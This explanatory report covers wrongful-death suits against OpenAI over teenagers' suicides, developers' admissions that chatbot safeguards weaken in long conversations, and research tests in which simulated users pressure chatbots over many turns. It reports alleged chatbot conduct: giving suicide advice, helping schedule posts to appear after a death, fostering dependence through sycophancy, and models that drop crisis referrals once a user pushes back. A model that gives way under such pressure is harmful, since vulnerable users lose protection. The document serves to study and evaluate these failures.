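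The family of Amaurie Lacey, who was 17, sued OpenAI in November 2025, in one of seven suits that the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project filed at the same time. The family alleges that he turned to ChatGPT for help and that it eventually advised him on how to end his life. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a motion covering those seven suits and the Raines'. Five of the eight suits concern deaths. Adam and Amaurie were the only minors among the dead, and the others were 23, 26 and 48.

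Lacey's family makes a legal claim that the Raines did not. They allege that OpenAI violated section 401(a) of the California Penal Code, which makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. Their civil suit relies on negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a law meant to protect people like the victim can itself establish carelessness. It is hard for them to show that the act was deliberate, because a court would not readily recognise intentions in a language model. They will probably have to argue that OpenAI's design decisions were deliberate enough.

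The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, is very different from Adam's. His parents' suit, filed on 14 October 2026, alleges that his conversations with ChatGPT slowly changed subject. *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (LBCI, 2026) reports that he had used ChatGPT occasionally for nearly three years, for homework, cameras and hiking routes. In January 2026 he decided to read Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. Over the next three months, the family says, the chatbot led him to Nietzsche, nihilism and existentialism, and presented suicide in a harmful way despite having information about his age.

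At about 2.10 a.m. on 30 March, Mathias asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life. He died on 22 April. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports allegations that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services, that it said the philosopher Seneca died in "classic Stoic fashion", and that it helped Mathias schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

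A safeguard would have classed most of these conversations as harmless. A model that refused to discuss Nietzsche with a 15-year-old would be a poor tutor. Stoic writers discussed when a person might choose to die, so an accurate answer about them could be fine for one pupil and dangerous for another. A classifier for signs of crisis might not have flagged anything before late March. Mathias had not asked for anything that ChatGPT refused, so there was no refusal for a long conversation to weaken. If the family is right, ChatGPT made an idea steadily more attractive over many replies, each of which could have seemed harmless.

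So far there is little evidence that this is what happened. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) quotes Mathias's father, Charbel Habib, as saying that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Both are ordinary vocabulary in a discussion of Stoic ethics. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the firms representing the family, states that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. That leaves OpenAI without the kind of documented history it relied on in Adam's case, although teenagers can hide distress from everyone around them. If Mathias was already struggling, he might also have been drawn to writers who dwell on suffering, and his interest in philosophy would then be partly a symptom.

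It is also unclear how much he used ChatGPT. His father describes "a few conversations" over three months, while Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the family, describes months of conversations. If the father's account is closer, harm does not require the heavy use alleged in Adam's case, and a reminder to take a break would have done little to help his son.

Mathias died about a year after Adam. By then, OpenAI had introduced parental controls and alerts to parents with linked accounts. His mother, Soha Habib, told LBCI that ChatGPT had 23 days to warn her.

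### Where the litigation stands

The families' suits in California are now before one judge. Lawyers asked for the cases to be coordinated in November 2025, and Judge Stephen M. Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court agreed in early 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Those who opposed coordination included one plaintiffs' lawyer and Matthew Raine. The proceeding is called ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP No. 5431). MLex counted 12 suits in it, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13.

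In a coordinated proceeding, unlike a class action, each family keeps its own claim, and a single judge handles the questions they share, including which internal documents OpenAI must hand over. This spares the courts from deciding the same dispute many times, though a family that sued first may wait longer. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* lists Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego among the counties the suits came from. By 1 December 2026 the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal.

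The families' strict liability claims, which do not require proof of carelessness, depend on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because strict product liability applies to products. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Judge Conway rejected a similar argument over design defects in Garcia's case, but her ruling does not bind a California judge. If OpenAI wins the point, the families would still have their negligence claims. The same article predicts disputes over the First Amendment and over Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The Nelson family's suit also cites a California law that stops AI companies from defending themselves by claiming that a chatbot caused harm autonomously.

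As of the start of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to any of the three teenagers' deaths, or to have announced a trial date. In April, a federal judge refused to let OpenAI out of a related case about Stein-Erik Soelberg, an adult who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI argued that the federal suit duplicated one in state court, but Judge Richard Seeborg found the claims different enough for both to continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). He did not rule on what the chatbot had done.

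States have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent and of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to make people dependent. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. The Raines make the same allegation about their son.

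The states have an easier case to prove than the families do. A consumer protection case can depend on whether the company's safety claims misled people, and generally doesn't require proof that a chatbot caused a particular death. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, which are central to OpenAI's defence against his parents, would matter much less in such a case, and what the company knew about its safeguards when it made those claims would matter more.

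OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT, that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on the app on average. That average may well be right and still not reflect how much time the users in these cases spent on ChatGPT. Adam was spending about fifteen times that long on it by March 2025, according to the Raines' figures.

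The families and the states want changes to ChatGPT as well as money. The Raines ask for age verification, parental consent for minors and a rule that ChatGPT end any conversation in which methods of suicide or self-harm come up, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). They also want OpenAI to delete models and training data built from minors' conversations that it obtained without appropriate safeguards, according to *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025). The rule about ending conversations would have stopped the exchanges of 21 March at the first question, but it would also have ended the conversation for a boy who, by OpenAI's account, was telling ChatGPT that no one else was listening.

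## What developers admit about long conversations

OpenAI published its account of ChatGPT's safeguards on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued. In one paragraph, it admitted that the safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. Reporters covered the admission within a day, and the Raines' lawyers later cited it in their amended complaint. Since then, OpenAI has published many scores for long or multi-turn conversations, Anthropic has published some, and other developers have published very few.

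### The August 2025 statement

OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and can sometimes be less reliable in long ones, because "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a user who correctly gets a hotline number when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period might eventually get an answer that breaks the company's rules.

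Saying that safety training "degrades" means that each reply becomes more likely to fail as a conversation goes on, not just that a longer conversation has more chances for failure. The word is loose, though, because talking to a user doesn't change the parameters that training set. The trained habits apparently have less influence on the reply as the text in the context window grows.

OpenAI gave no rate for these failures. It didn't define a "long" conversation or say which models were affected. GPT-5 had become ChatGPT's default model that month, while Adam Raine had used GPT-4o. In the post, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 produced over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, but it gave no such figure for long conversations.

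OpenAI also did not say when it found the problem. Its phrase "We have learned over time" could describe a discovery in 2023 or one in July 2025. The date matters to the Raines' claim of intentional misconduct, which would be stronger if OpenAI knew about the weakness while Adam was still using ChatGPT.

In the same paragraph, OpenAI also said it was researching ways to make its safeguards hold across several conversations, so that someone who expressed suicidal intent in one chat would still get an appropriate response in the next. It evidently could not count on this at the time. OpenAI has since added safety summaries, which carry earlier warning signs into later replies.

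An OpenAI spokesperson repeated the admission almost word for word the next day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* (2025). The headline left out the company's "may", "sometimes" and "parts of", which made a possibility sound like a general fact. Gizmodo also reported that Jay Edelson, the Raines' lead lawyer, claimed his team had tested several chatbots and found the problem worse with GPT-4o, especially in the paid version. The article gives no details of those tests, so the results are hard to assess.

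OpenAI's position in court fits poorly with its August example. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI blames Adam for disguising his intentions, but the user in the August example states his intent openly and keeps talking, and the safeguard still fails. Saltz and Leibowicz blur the two situations by describing a user who slowly talks a model out of its rules. The distinction matters because a company can more plausibly blame a user who set out to defeat a safeguard than one who kept talking until it failed.

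### The October 2025 measurements

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI reported how an update to GPT-5, released on 3 October, had changed ChatGPT's replies. More than 170 clinicians had helped with the work. For suicide and self-harm, the company reported these results:

- On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated grader found that 91% of the updated model's replies complied with OpenAI's guidelines, compared with 77% for the August version of GPT-5.
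- Clinicians judged that the new model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, in a sample of 630.
- In live traffic, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines had dropped by 65%.
- On a new set of long conversations, which OpenAI had chosen because models were likely to fail on them, its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability".

OpenAI picked hard cases for its tests and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The rates probably overstate how often ChatGPT fails a typical user. But a test built from an older model's failures is unlikely to include the kinds of mistake that only its successor makes, so the comparison probably makes the newer model look better than it is.

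The reductions are also easy to misread. In *ChatGPT*, its report on the figures, the German technology site heise online took a cut of 65% to 80% to mean that more than 20% of replies still fell short. The percentages apply only to the replies that were already bad. If 10% of replies had fallen short before the update, between 2% and 3.5% would do so after it. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate in live traffic, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual rate after the update.

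The clinicians' 71% to 77% agreement with one another also limits the precision of these scores. Suppose two clinicians judge the same reply, each is wrong with probability e, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 - e)² + e². Agreement of 75% then implies an e of about 15%. A perfect grader would match a single clinician only about 85% of the time, so it is doubtful that a score of 91% is accurate to within a few points.

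Comparisons between models are more reliable. Random rating errors push both models' scores towards the middle and make a real difference look smaller, so the true improvement over GPT-4o could be greater than 52%. This reasoning fails if the clinicians shared a bias, such as a preference for one model's tone.

### What "over 95% reliability" could mean

OpenAI did not say what it counted to get 95%, and the possible answers differ greatly. The example here is a conversation with 50 replies, a length chosen only for illustration.

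If 95% of 50-reply conversations contained no failure, and failures were independent, each reply would be safe with probability 0.95^(1/50), or about 99.9%. That would be impressive for conversations chosen to be hard.

If 95% of individual replies were safe, the chance that all 50 replies in a conversation were safe would be 0.95^50, or about 8%. The average conversation would contain two or three unsafe replies. The 8% figure applies only if failures are independent, but they tend to cluster. In the extreme case, where all the unsafe replies fell in one conversation out of 20 and every reply in that conversation was unsafe, 95% of conversations would have no failures.

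OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, does not settle the question because it has no results for long conversations. It reports a measure called not_unsafe, the share of individual outputs that OpenAI's policies allow.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published in November, explains that the company's tests for sensitive situations are typically very long conversations whose earlier turns already contain bad replies from past models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, adds that the standard tests grade only the final reply. If OpenAI built the October set the same way, 95% is the share of long conversations in which the last reply was acceptable, at a point where a good reply is unusually hard to give. The 8% would then be too pessimistic for an ordinary 50-turn conversation, but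 a fair warning about one that had already gone wrong.

The October post includes a chart comparing models over the length of a conversation. According to its caption, the October model is safer and its safety "holds up better over long conversations". This is the closest OpenAI has come to publishing p(t), the chance of an unsafe reply at each turn. The caption also suggests that the other models in the chart declined more with length, which would support the August admission. The test used conversations asking for instructions for self-harm or suicide. The 95% probably comes from that test, in which case it measures how well the model withheld instructions. It would not cover a case like Juliana Peralta's, in which the character discouraged suicide but, according to the suit, gave her no crisis resources.

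OpenAI's scores for the October update on suicide and self-harm vary with the test, and one of the gains later disappeared:

| Published in | What OpenAI measured | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| October post | Replies that follow its guidelines | 77% | 91% |
| October addendum | Allowed replies, self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| October addendum | Allowed replies, self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
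| November addendum | Allowed replies, self-harm intent | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| November addendum | Allowed replies, self-harm instructions | 85.8% | 94.3% |

Both addenda report an improvement on requests for instructions, but only October's reports one on messages that express intent. OpenAI had warned that its tests might change, and the second improvement was modest and disappeared within weeks, so it may never have been very reliable.

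### OpenAI's scores since then

OpenAI has since adopted a better test for long conversations, in which a simulated user (a language model or script playing a distressed person) responds to what the chatbot says. The grader checks every chatbot reply. OpenAI defines the score as the share of messages that don't violate policy, although it also says it evaluates whether "any" reply does, which sounds like a pass or fail for the whole conversation.

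The self-harm scores on this test, from the May 2026 card and from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which came out on 6 August, are:

| Model | May 2026 card | August 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 84.2% | |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 97.6% | |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 92.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 91.3% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | | 96.7% |
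| GPT-5.6 Luna | | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 90.1% |

Newer models do not always score higher. In May OpenAI accurately called GPT-5.5 Instant "largely comparable" to GPT-5.3 Instant. But GPT-5.2 Instant had scored much higher than both, and the share of unsafe replies rose from 2.4% to 8.7% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. A company can miss a decline over two releases if it compares each model only with the previous one.

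In August OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant for paying users, did significantly worse on self-harm, with 9.9% of its replies unsafe compared with 3.3%. If failures were independent, the chance of 20 replies with none unsafe would fall from about 51% to about 12%.

OpenAI released the model anyway. It said that online testing, in which some real users get the new model, had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and that it would look into the discrepancy. Online tests capture how people actually behave, which a simulated user may not, but they are poor at detecting rare events, so this result is only mildly reassuring. In November, OpenAI had described its own online measurements as having "wide error bars". Suppose a test covers a million messages, 500 of which show signs of suicidal thinking, and 2% of the replies to those 500 are unsafe.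 That makes 10 unsafe replies. If the new model doubled the rate, a test of the same size would find about 20, and chance alone could produce a gap that large.

The table also shows that these scores mean little outside their own card. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 92.4% in May and 81.6% in August, a bigger gap than the drop OpenAI called significant. OpenAI says it keeps revising its graders, data and policies, and scores the latest version of each older model. That is reasonable, but it means readers can't compare the published scores across cards to learn whether ChatGPT has become safer in long conversations since August 2025.

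These scores are also averages over all the turns in a conversation. A model that fails on 10% of replies throughout gets the same score as one whose failure rate rises steadily from zero to 20%, though only the second has the problem OpenAI admitted to. OpenAI must have the data to tell them apart, since its grader scores every message.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol gave allowed replies in 98.7% of hard self-harm cases for users under 18. These cases are among the company's standard tests, so the score is weak evidence of how the model treats a teenager who has been talking to it for hours. However, OpenAI runs its main tests without the classifiers and other protections around the model, so real users may see fewer unsafe replies than any of these figures suggest.

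OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which covers its next flagship model, describes conversations in which no single message shows that the user may intend harm, but the whole conversation does. Sewell Setzer's last exchange with his Character.AI character was of this kind. OpenAI reports significant gains over earlier models on tests of such conversations, and says Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety evaluations.

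### Anthropic

Anthropic used milder words than OpenAI. In its December 2025 post on user wellbeing, it wrote that a model's behaviour "sometimes evolves" over a conversation as the user shares more context. That could describe a model improving as it learns more, and Anthropic did not say that its safety training degrades. By Anthropic's scores, however, Claude Opus 4.1, its leading model until a few months earlier, responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages involving clear risk but in only 56% of multi-turn scenarios.

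Part of that gap comes from a stricter standard. To pass a multi-turn scenario, Claude had to, among other things, ask clarifying questions and offer resources without being overbearing, and avoid sharing too much or refusing too often. A model could fail by being clumsy rather than dangerous, and Anthropic didn't report how many failures were of each kind.

Another Anthropic test comes closer to the problem OpenAI described. Anthropic took real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, which users had shared through a feedback button, and had newer models continue them from the middle. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, some of them poor. A model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which Anthropic compares to steering a ship that is already moving. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet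 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%.

Sonnet 4.5 therefore failed on about 27% of these conversations, compared with 1.3% of single messages involving clear risk. The two tests used different material, and people who press a feedback button are not typical users, so the twentyfold difference is only a rough guide. Still, it is some of the best evidence from any developer that earlier messages in a conversation affect whether the next reply is safe. Opus 4.5 did much better on the same conversations, which shows that the effect varies between models.

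Anthropic also tried this with conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic did not select conversations that had gone wrong, so many of them may have needed no correction. It attributes Haiku's higher rate to training that emphasised pushing back. Its testers sometimes found the pushback excessive, and Anthropic says it reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. A model that disagrees more may be safer for someone in despair, but it can also seem less warm.

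### Google, Meta, Character.AI and others

Other developers have disclosed much less. In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz compared the main companies' public policies and named Anthropic and OpenAI as having spoken publicly about safeguards weakening over a conversation. They found that companies did not consistently provide clear documentation of how they detect a crisis, respond to it and measure success.

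Google's published approach avoids part of the problem. If Gemini stops and shows crisis resources when it flags a message as high-risk, the safeguard can't weaken in later replies. But a user whose distress comes out gradually may never send a message that the filter flags. Google appears not to have published figures for how often the filter misses such users.

According to the primer, Meta's documents are written for other companies. Meta offers developers who build on its Llama models an optional classifier with a category for suicide and self-harm, which they can use to block replies that encourage either. xAI, which makes Grok, treats self-harm as a critical harm, but its chatbot reportedly shares crisis resources inconsistently. The terms of use of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did not mention self-harm.

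The comparison omits Character.AI because the primer focuses on general-purpose chatbots. The company also appears to have published no scores for long conversations, although its app is meant for long conversations with one character.

Saltz and Leibowicz report that legal sensitivity and competition limit what developers share with one another. OpenAI's experience probably hasn't encouraged other companies to be more open, since its August 2025 admission is now part of the case against it. A company that has never measured how its safeguards hold up over hundreds of messages has no such findings for a plaintiff to use.

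## How tests show chatbots giving way over many turns

OpenAI and Anthropic publish scores from tests that outsiders can't rerun. In 2026, university researchers and testing companies published multi-turn tests of their own. In most of them, chatbots did worse later in a conversation than at the start. Few of the tests can show whether the conversation's length or the user's persistence caused the decline.

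### How a test is built

Researchers can't ethically put a person in crisis in front of a chatbot to see whether it fails, so most of these tests use a simulated user. They write a profile with a history, a problem and something the user wants from the chatbot. A language model then writes the user's messages, either following a script or adapting to the chatbot's last reply. A grader, usually another language model working from written criteria, scores the chatbot's replies.

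*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, published in February 2026, tested nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta in conversations with simulated users. Its framework, SIM-VAIL, combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a harmful belief, permission to do something risky or a chatbot to depend on. Each of the 30 resulting profiles talked to each chatbot three times, for a total of 810 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. It was instructed to choose messages likely to bring out a failure, but not to ask outright for instructions for self-harm. A grader scored each chatbot reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

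*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models more aggressively, using a program that revised its approach up to five times whenever a conversation of up to ten turns failed to produce enough harm. The program succeeded in 91% to nearly 100% of attempts, depending on the model. Anything rated 2 or more on a five-point severity scale counted as a success, which is a low bar. The results show that a search can find a harmful conversation for almost any model and almost any type of harm, but they don't measure how often an ordinary user would have one.

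### What happened as conversations went on

In SIM-VAIL, concern scores rose with turn number, fastest for simulated users with mania or psychosis and more slowly for those with depression. Conversations ran for at most 10 turns, with a median of 8. The simulated user ended a conversation once it judged that the chatbot had clearly failed, so later turns came disproportionately from conversations in which the chatbot had not clearly failed. Scores rose with turn number even though this should have lowered the later ones.

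The researchers then used a clustering method, which sorts similar curves into a chosen number of groups, to divide the conversations into four patterns:

- Low risk: the score hardly moved.
- Gradual escalation: the score crept up over the turns.
- Early escalation: the score rose after the first turn and stayed high.
- Recovery: the score rose and then fell.

Only gradual escalation closely resembles what OpenAI described in August 2025. Chatbots in the early escalation group had weak safeguards almost from the start, so longer conversations mainly exposed users to more unsafe replies. An average over all 810 conversations combines these patterns, and their proportions differed between chatbots and between profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest possible score, so a chatbot can stay safe under this kind of pressure for ten turns.

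Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, measured the turn at which a chatbot first crossed a safety boundary. They created 50 virtual patients and had each one talk to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 for up to 20 turns. In one version, the patient followed a script that moved from everyday stress towards requests the chatbot should decline. In the other, the patient adapted to each reply and pressed on any sign of weakness. The chatbots crossed a boundary in 87.3% of scripted conversations and 88% of adaptive ones, but the first breach came at turn 9.21 on average with scripted patients and turn 4.64 with adaptive ones.

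If p(t), the chance of an unsafe reply at each turn, were constant, a total of about 87% by turn 20 would require roughly 10% per turn, and the average breach would come at about turn 7. The scripted breaches came later on average, so the chance of a breach must have risen during the conversation, though the script's increasing demands might explain the whole rise. The adaptive breaches came earlier than turn 7 on average, so the risk was highest near the beginning, perhaps because the conversations that were easiest to break ended first.

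The high totals depend on what Cheng and colleagues counted as a breach. About half were absolute reassurances, such as telling the patient they would definitely be fine. Others were promises to act as a therapist or case manager, or language that made the chatbot the patient's main support. Approval of self-harm was much rarer. False reassurance can harm someone with panic disorder or someone hiding a crisis, but the 87% figure is not the rate at which chatbots endorse suicide.

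The longest simulated conversations come from Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They had a simulated user keep pursuing one unsafe request, unrelated to emotional distress, with three freely downloadable models. At the first reply, between 85% and 100% of answers were safe, depending on the model and the request. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the fifty-first it was 15% to 44%. (They count messages rather than turns, so their "depth 101" is 51 replies.)

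Averaged over the six combinations of model and request, the safe share fell from about 96% to 49% in the first six replies, or about nine points per reply. It then fell to about 31% over the next 45, or less than half a point per reply. If crisis conversations followed a similar pattern, a test of ten turns would catch most of the decline but overestimate its speed. That is only a guess, because the models were small by current standards and the requests were very different from those in crisis conversations.

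For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm lab. Human testers used ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI through teenage accounts, and Claude through an ordinary account because Anthropic doesn't allow users under 18. The work took four months, according to Klein's *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025).

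All four chatbots generally responded well to a single explicit statement about suicide, offering crisis lines and encouraging the user to tell a trusted adult. In longer conversations, where testers let symptoms emerge gradually, performance "degraded dramatically" and safety guardrails weakened. The researchers give excerpts rather than rates, so it's unclear how often this happened or at which turn. The finding is still some evidence, because it reflects psychiatrists' judgment and the products had their normal protections switched on. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (May 2026) reported on more than 3,100 exchanges with five apps built for therapy, which were often no safer than the general chatbots.

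### Separating length from pressure

A chatbot at turn 15 has more text in its context window than it had at turn 2, and in most of these tests the user has also been pushing for longer and asking for more. Either change could cause a rise in unsafe replies, so a researcher has to hold one fixed and change the other to separate their effects.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford and the testing company Vals AI, used 106 scenarios that clinicians wrote about teenagers aged 13 to 17. A simulated teenager talked to 18 chatbots for up to 20 turns. When a chatbot refused something or set a limit, the program copied the conversation and continued each copy differently. The teenager accepted the limit in one copy, asked again in a different way in another, and used emotional pressure in a third. Because the copies shared every earlier word, any difference between them must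 come from what the teenager did next or from the chance involved in generating replies.

With variants and repeated runs, this produced 32,555 conversations. When the teenager pushed back, chatbots failed more often by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Limit | No added instructions | Instructions saying the user is a teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Help with substance misuse | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Mental health diagnosis | 11.8 | 9.9 |
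| Medication advice | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Medical diagnosis | 7.3 | 4.5 |

Without the added instructions, more than 80% of the chatbots showed the increases on drugs, medication and mental health diagnosis. This is the clearest evidence that pressure alone weakens a safeguard. However, none of these limits concerns suicide. Discussing suicide methods is a different kind of mistake from naming a likely diagnosis, and developers have trained chatbots much harder against it.

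When the teenager turned down a suggestion of outside support, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points, with increases in 17 of the 18 chatbots. With the added instructions about the user's age and the risk of dependence, the rise was only 1.6 points. These instructions seem to protect against this kind of pressure much better than against demands for a diagnosis.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach, keeping the user's message fixed and changing how much conversation came before it. It used real transcripts from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to their chatbot use, mostly with GPT-4o. The program gave a newer model the transcript up to one of the user's messages, collected one reply, then scored and discarded it before moving to the next message in the original transcript.

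When the model also read the 350 messages before that stretch, it failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0% without them. The last message was the same, and no simulated user applied any pressure. This independent result comes closest to testing what OpenAI admitted.

This comparison has weaknesses. Only long conversations can supply 350 earlier messages, and the baseline seems to include shorter ones, so the two rates may come from partly different people. Moore and colleagues had also picked conversations that went wrong, and GPT-4o wrote most of the earlier replies in them. Adding 350 messages about homework instead might have had no effect. Moore and colleagues partly dealt with this by adjusting for how often the earlier replies had already shown the behaviour being measured. After that adjustment, each extra 100 messages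 was still associated with a fall of about 4 points in how often the model discouraged harm.

In these data, longer conversations made protective responses less likely, but after the same adjustment they had no clear effect on how often models actively helped with harm. That pattern fits Juliana Peralta's conversations with Hero better than it fits the Raines' account of ChatGPT in April 2025.

SIM-VAIL includes a third kind of experiment, which changed one message in the middle of a conversation. The researchers found the first reply in each conversation with a concern score of at least 7. When they replaced the user message before it with a calmer one and regenerated the reply, the score dropped sharply. When they instead replaced the chatbot's reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue, later replies were safer for at least five turns. The lasting difference was modest, about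 0.4 on the ten-point scale, but it shows that a chatbot's own mistake makes its later replies slightly less safe, an effect that neither the user's mood nor the number of turns can explain.

| Test | Longest conversation | What differs between the conversations compared | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock and colleagues | 20 turns | The teenager's response to a limit or an offer of help | Pressure |
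| Moore and colleagues | About 370 messages | How much earlier conversation the model reads | Length, with the doubts above |
| *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* | 10 turns | One rewritten message | The effect of a single message |
| Cheng and colleagues | 20 turns | Scripted or adaptive pressure | The kind of pressure |
| Salmani and Lewis | 51 replies | Position in the conversation | Neither length nor pressure alone |

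Salmani and Lewis partly separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of what the user says. They scored the simulated user's messages as well as the model's replies. In the long conversations, the user's messages became less overtly harmful while the replies kept getting worse, so harsher messages don't explain the decline. But a mild message can still pursue a harmful aim, and Salmani and Lewis say they have not isolated the effect of length.

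One change in a teenager's attitude and 350 extra messages each moved failure rates by about 11 points. The match is probably a coincidence, because the two tests used different models, behaviours and graders. Together, the tests show that both effects exist, and a long conversation with a distressed person who keeps rejecting help would combine them.

### The steps of drift into compliance

Together, the tests and the lawsuits suggest a sequence. The user discloses that they are in danger, and the chatbot responds correctly, with concern and a referral. The user then pushes back or reframes the request, and the chatbot softens its reply. Finally, the chatbot validates the user's plan or helps with it. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

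Simulated users disclose because their profiles require it, so the tests provide little evidence about when real people disclose. Mock and colleagues varied how openly the simulated teenager spoke, and this changed failure rates less than whether the teenager accepted help or a limit.

Chatbots often respond correctly at first when the disclosure is explicit, as the Common Sense testers found, but much less often when it is indirect. In SAFE-Teen, chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, and telling them that the user was a teenager made no difference. Many dangerous conversations may therefore never include a refusal or referral that could weaken over later turns.

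SAFE-Teen's matched copies show directly that pushback leads to weaker replies about diagnosis, drugs and medication, but the evidence for self-harm is more indirect. Mock and colleagues examined the saved reasoning that some models write before they reply. In 6% of cases, the reasoning identified a risk but then set aside a step that the safety criteria required, and 68% of the replies that followed were failures. The reason given was almost always that the teenager had already refused. In one example, the model planned not to push crisis resources because the user had said they didn't want to tell anyone or call anywhere.

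This may be the most useful finding in these tests, because it shows how a chatbot can soften its reply while appearing to respect the user's wishes. The chatbot dropped the question when the teenager said no, while a good counsellor would listen but come back to it in another way. The percentages are rough because the saved text may leave out part of what produced the reply, and an automated grader did the sorting.

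In a Common Sense test, a tester described a symptom to Meta AI, which raised the possibility of an eating disorder and mentioned people who could help. The tester said it was only an upset stomach. After that one denial, Meta AI accepted the explanation and suggested seeing a healthcare provider about stomach problems. In another conversation, Claude kept raising concerns about a tester's impulsive decisions even though the tester tried several times to play them down, and its advice became more urgent.

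Referrals can also become less frequent without any denial. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations with simulated users who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o and GPT-5, used through the ChatGPT website, suggested outside help at similar overall rates, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at turn 4. A total for the whole conversation would not show this timing, and neither do the totals in the Raine case.

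The last step, from a softened reply to validation or help, has the least evidence behind it. SIM-VAIL's rewriting experiment shows that one bad reply makes the next somewhat worse. Cheng and colleagues stopped each conversation at the first breach, so their results don't show what would have followed. Moore and colleagues found no clear rise in active help as conversations grew longer. None of these tests scores every step of a conversation in which a suicidal user gets a correct referral, pushes back, and then gets help with a suicide plan. The main evidence for that whole sequence is the families' complaints, especially the Raines' account of 21 March 2025, when ChatGPT answered after first refusing.

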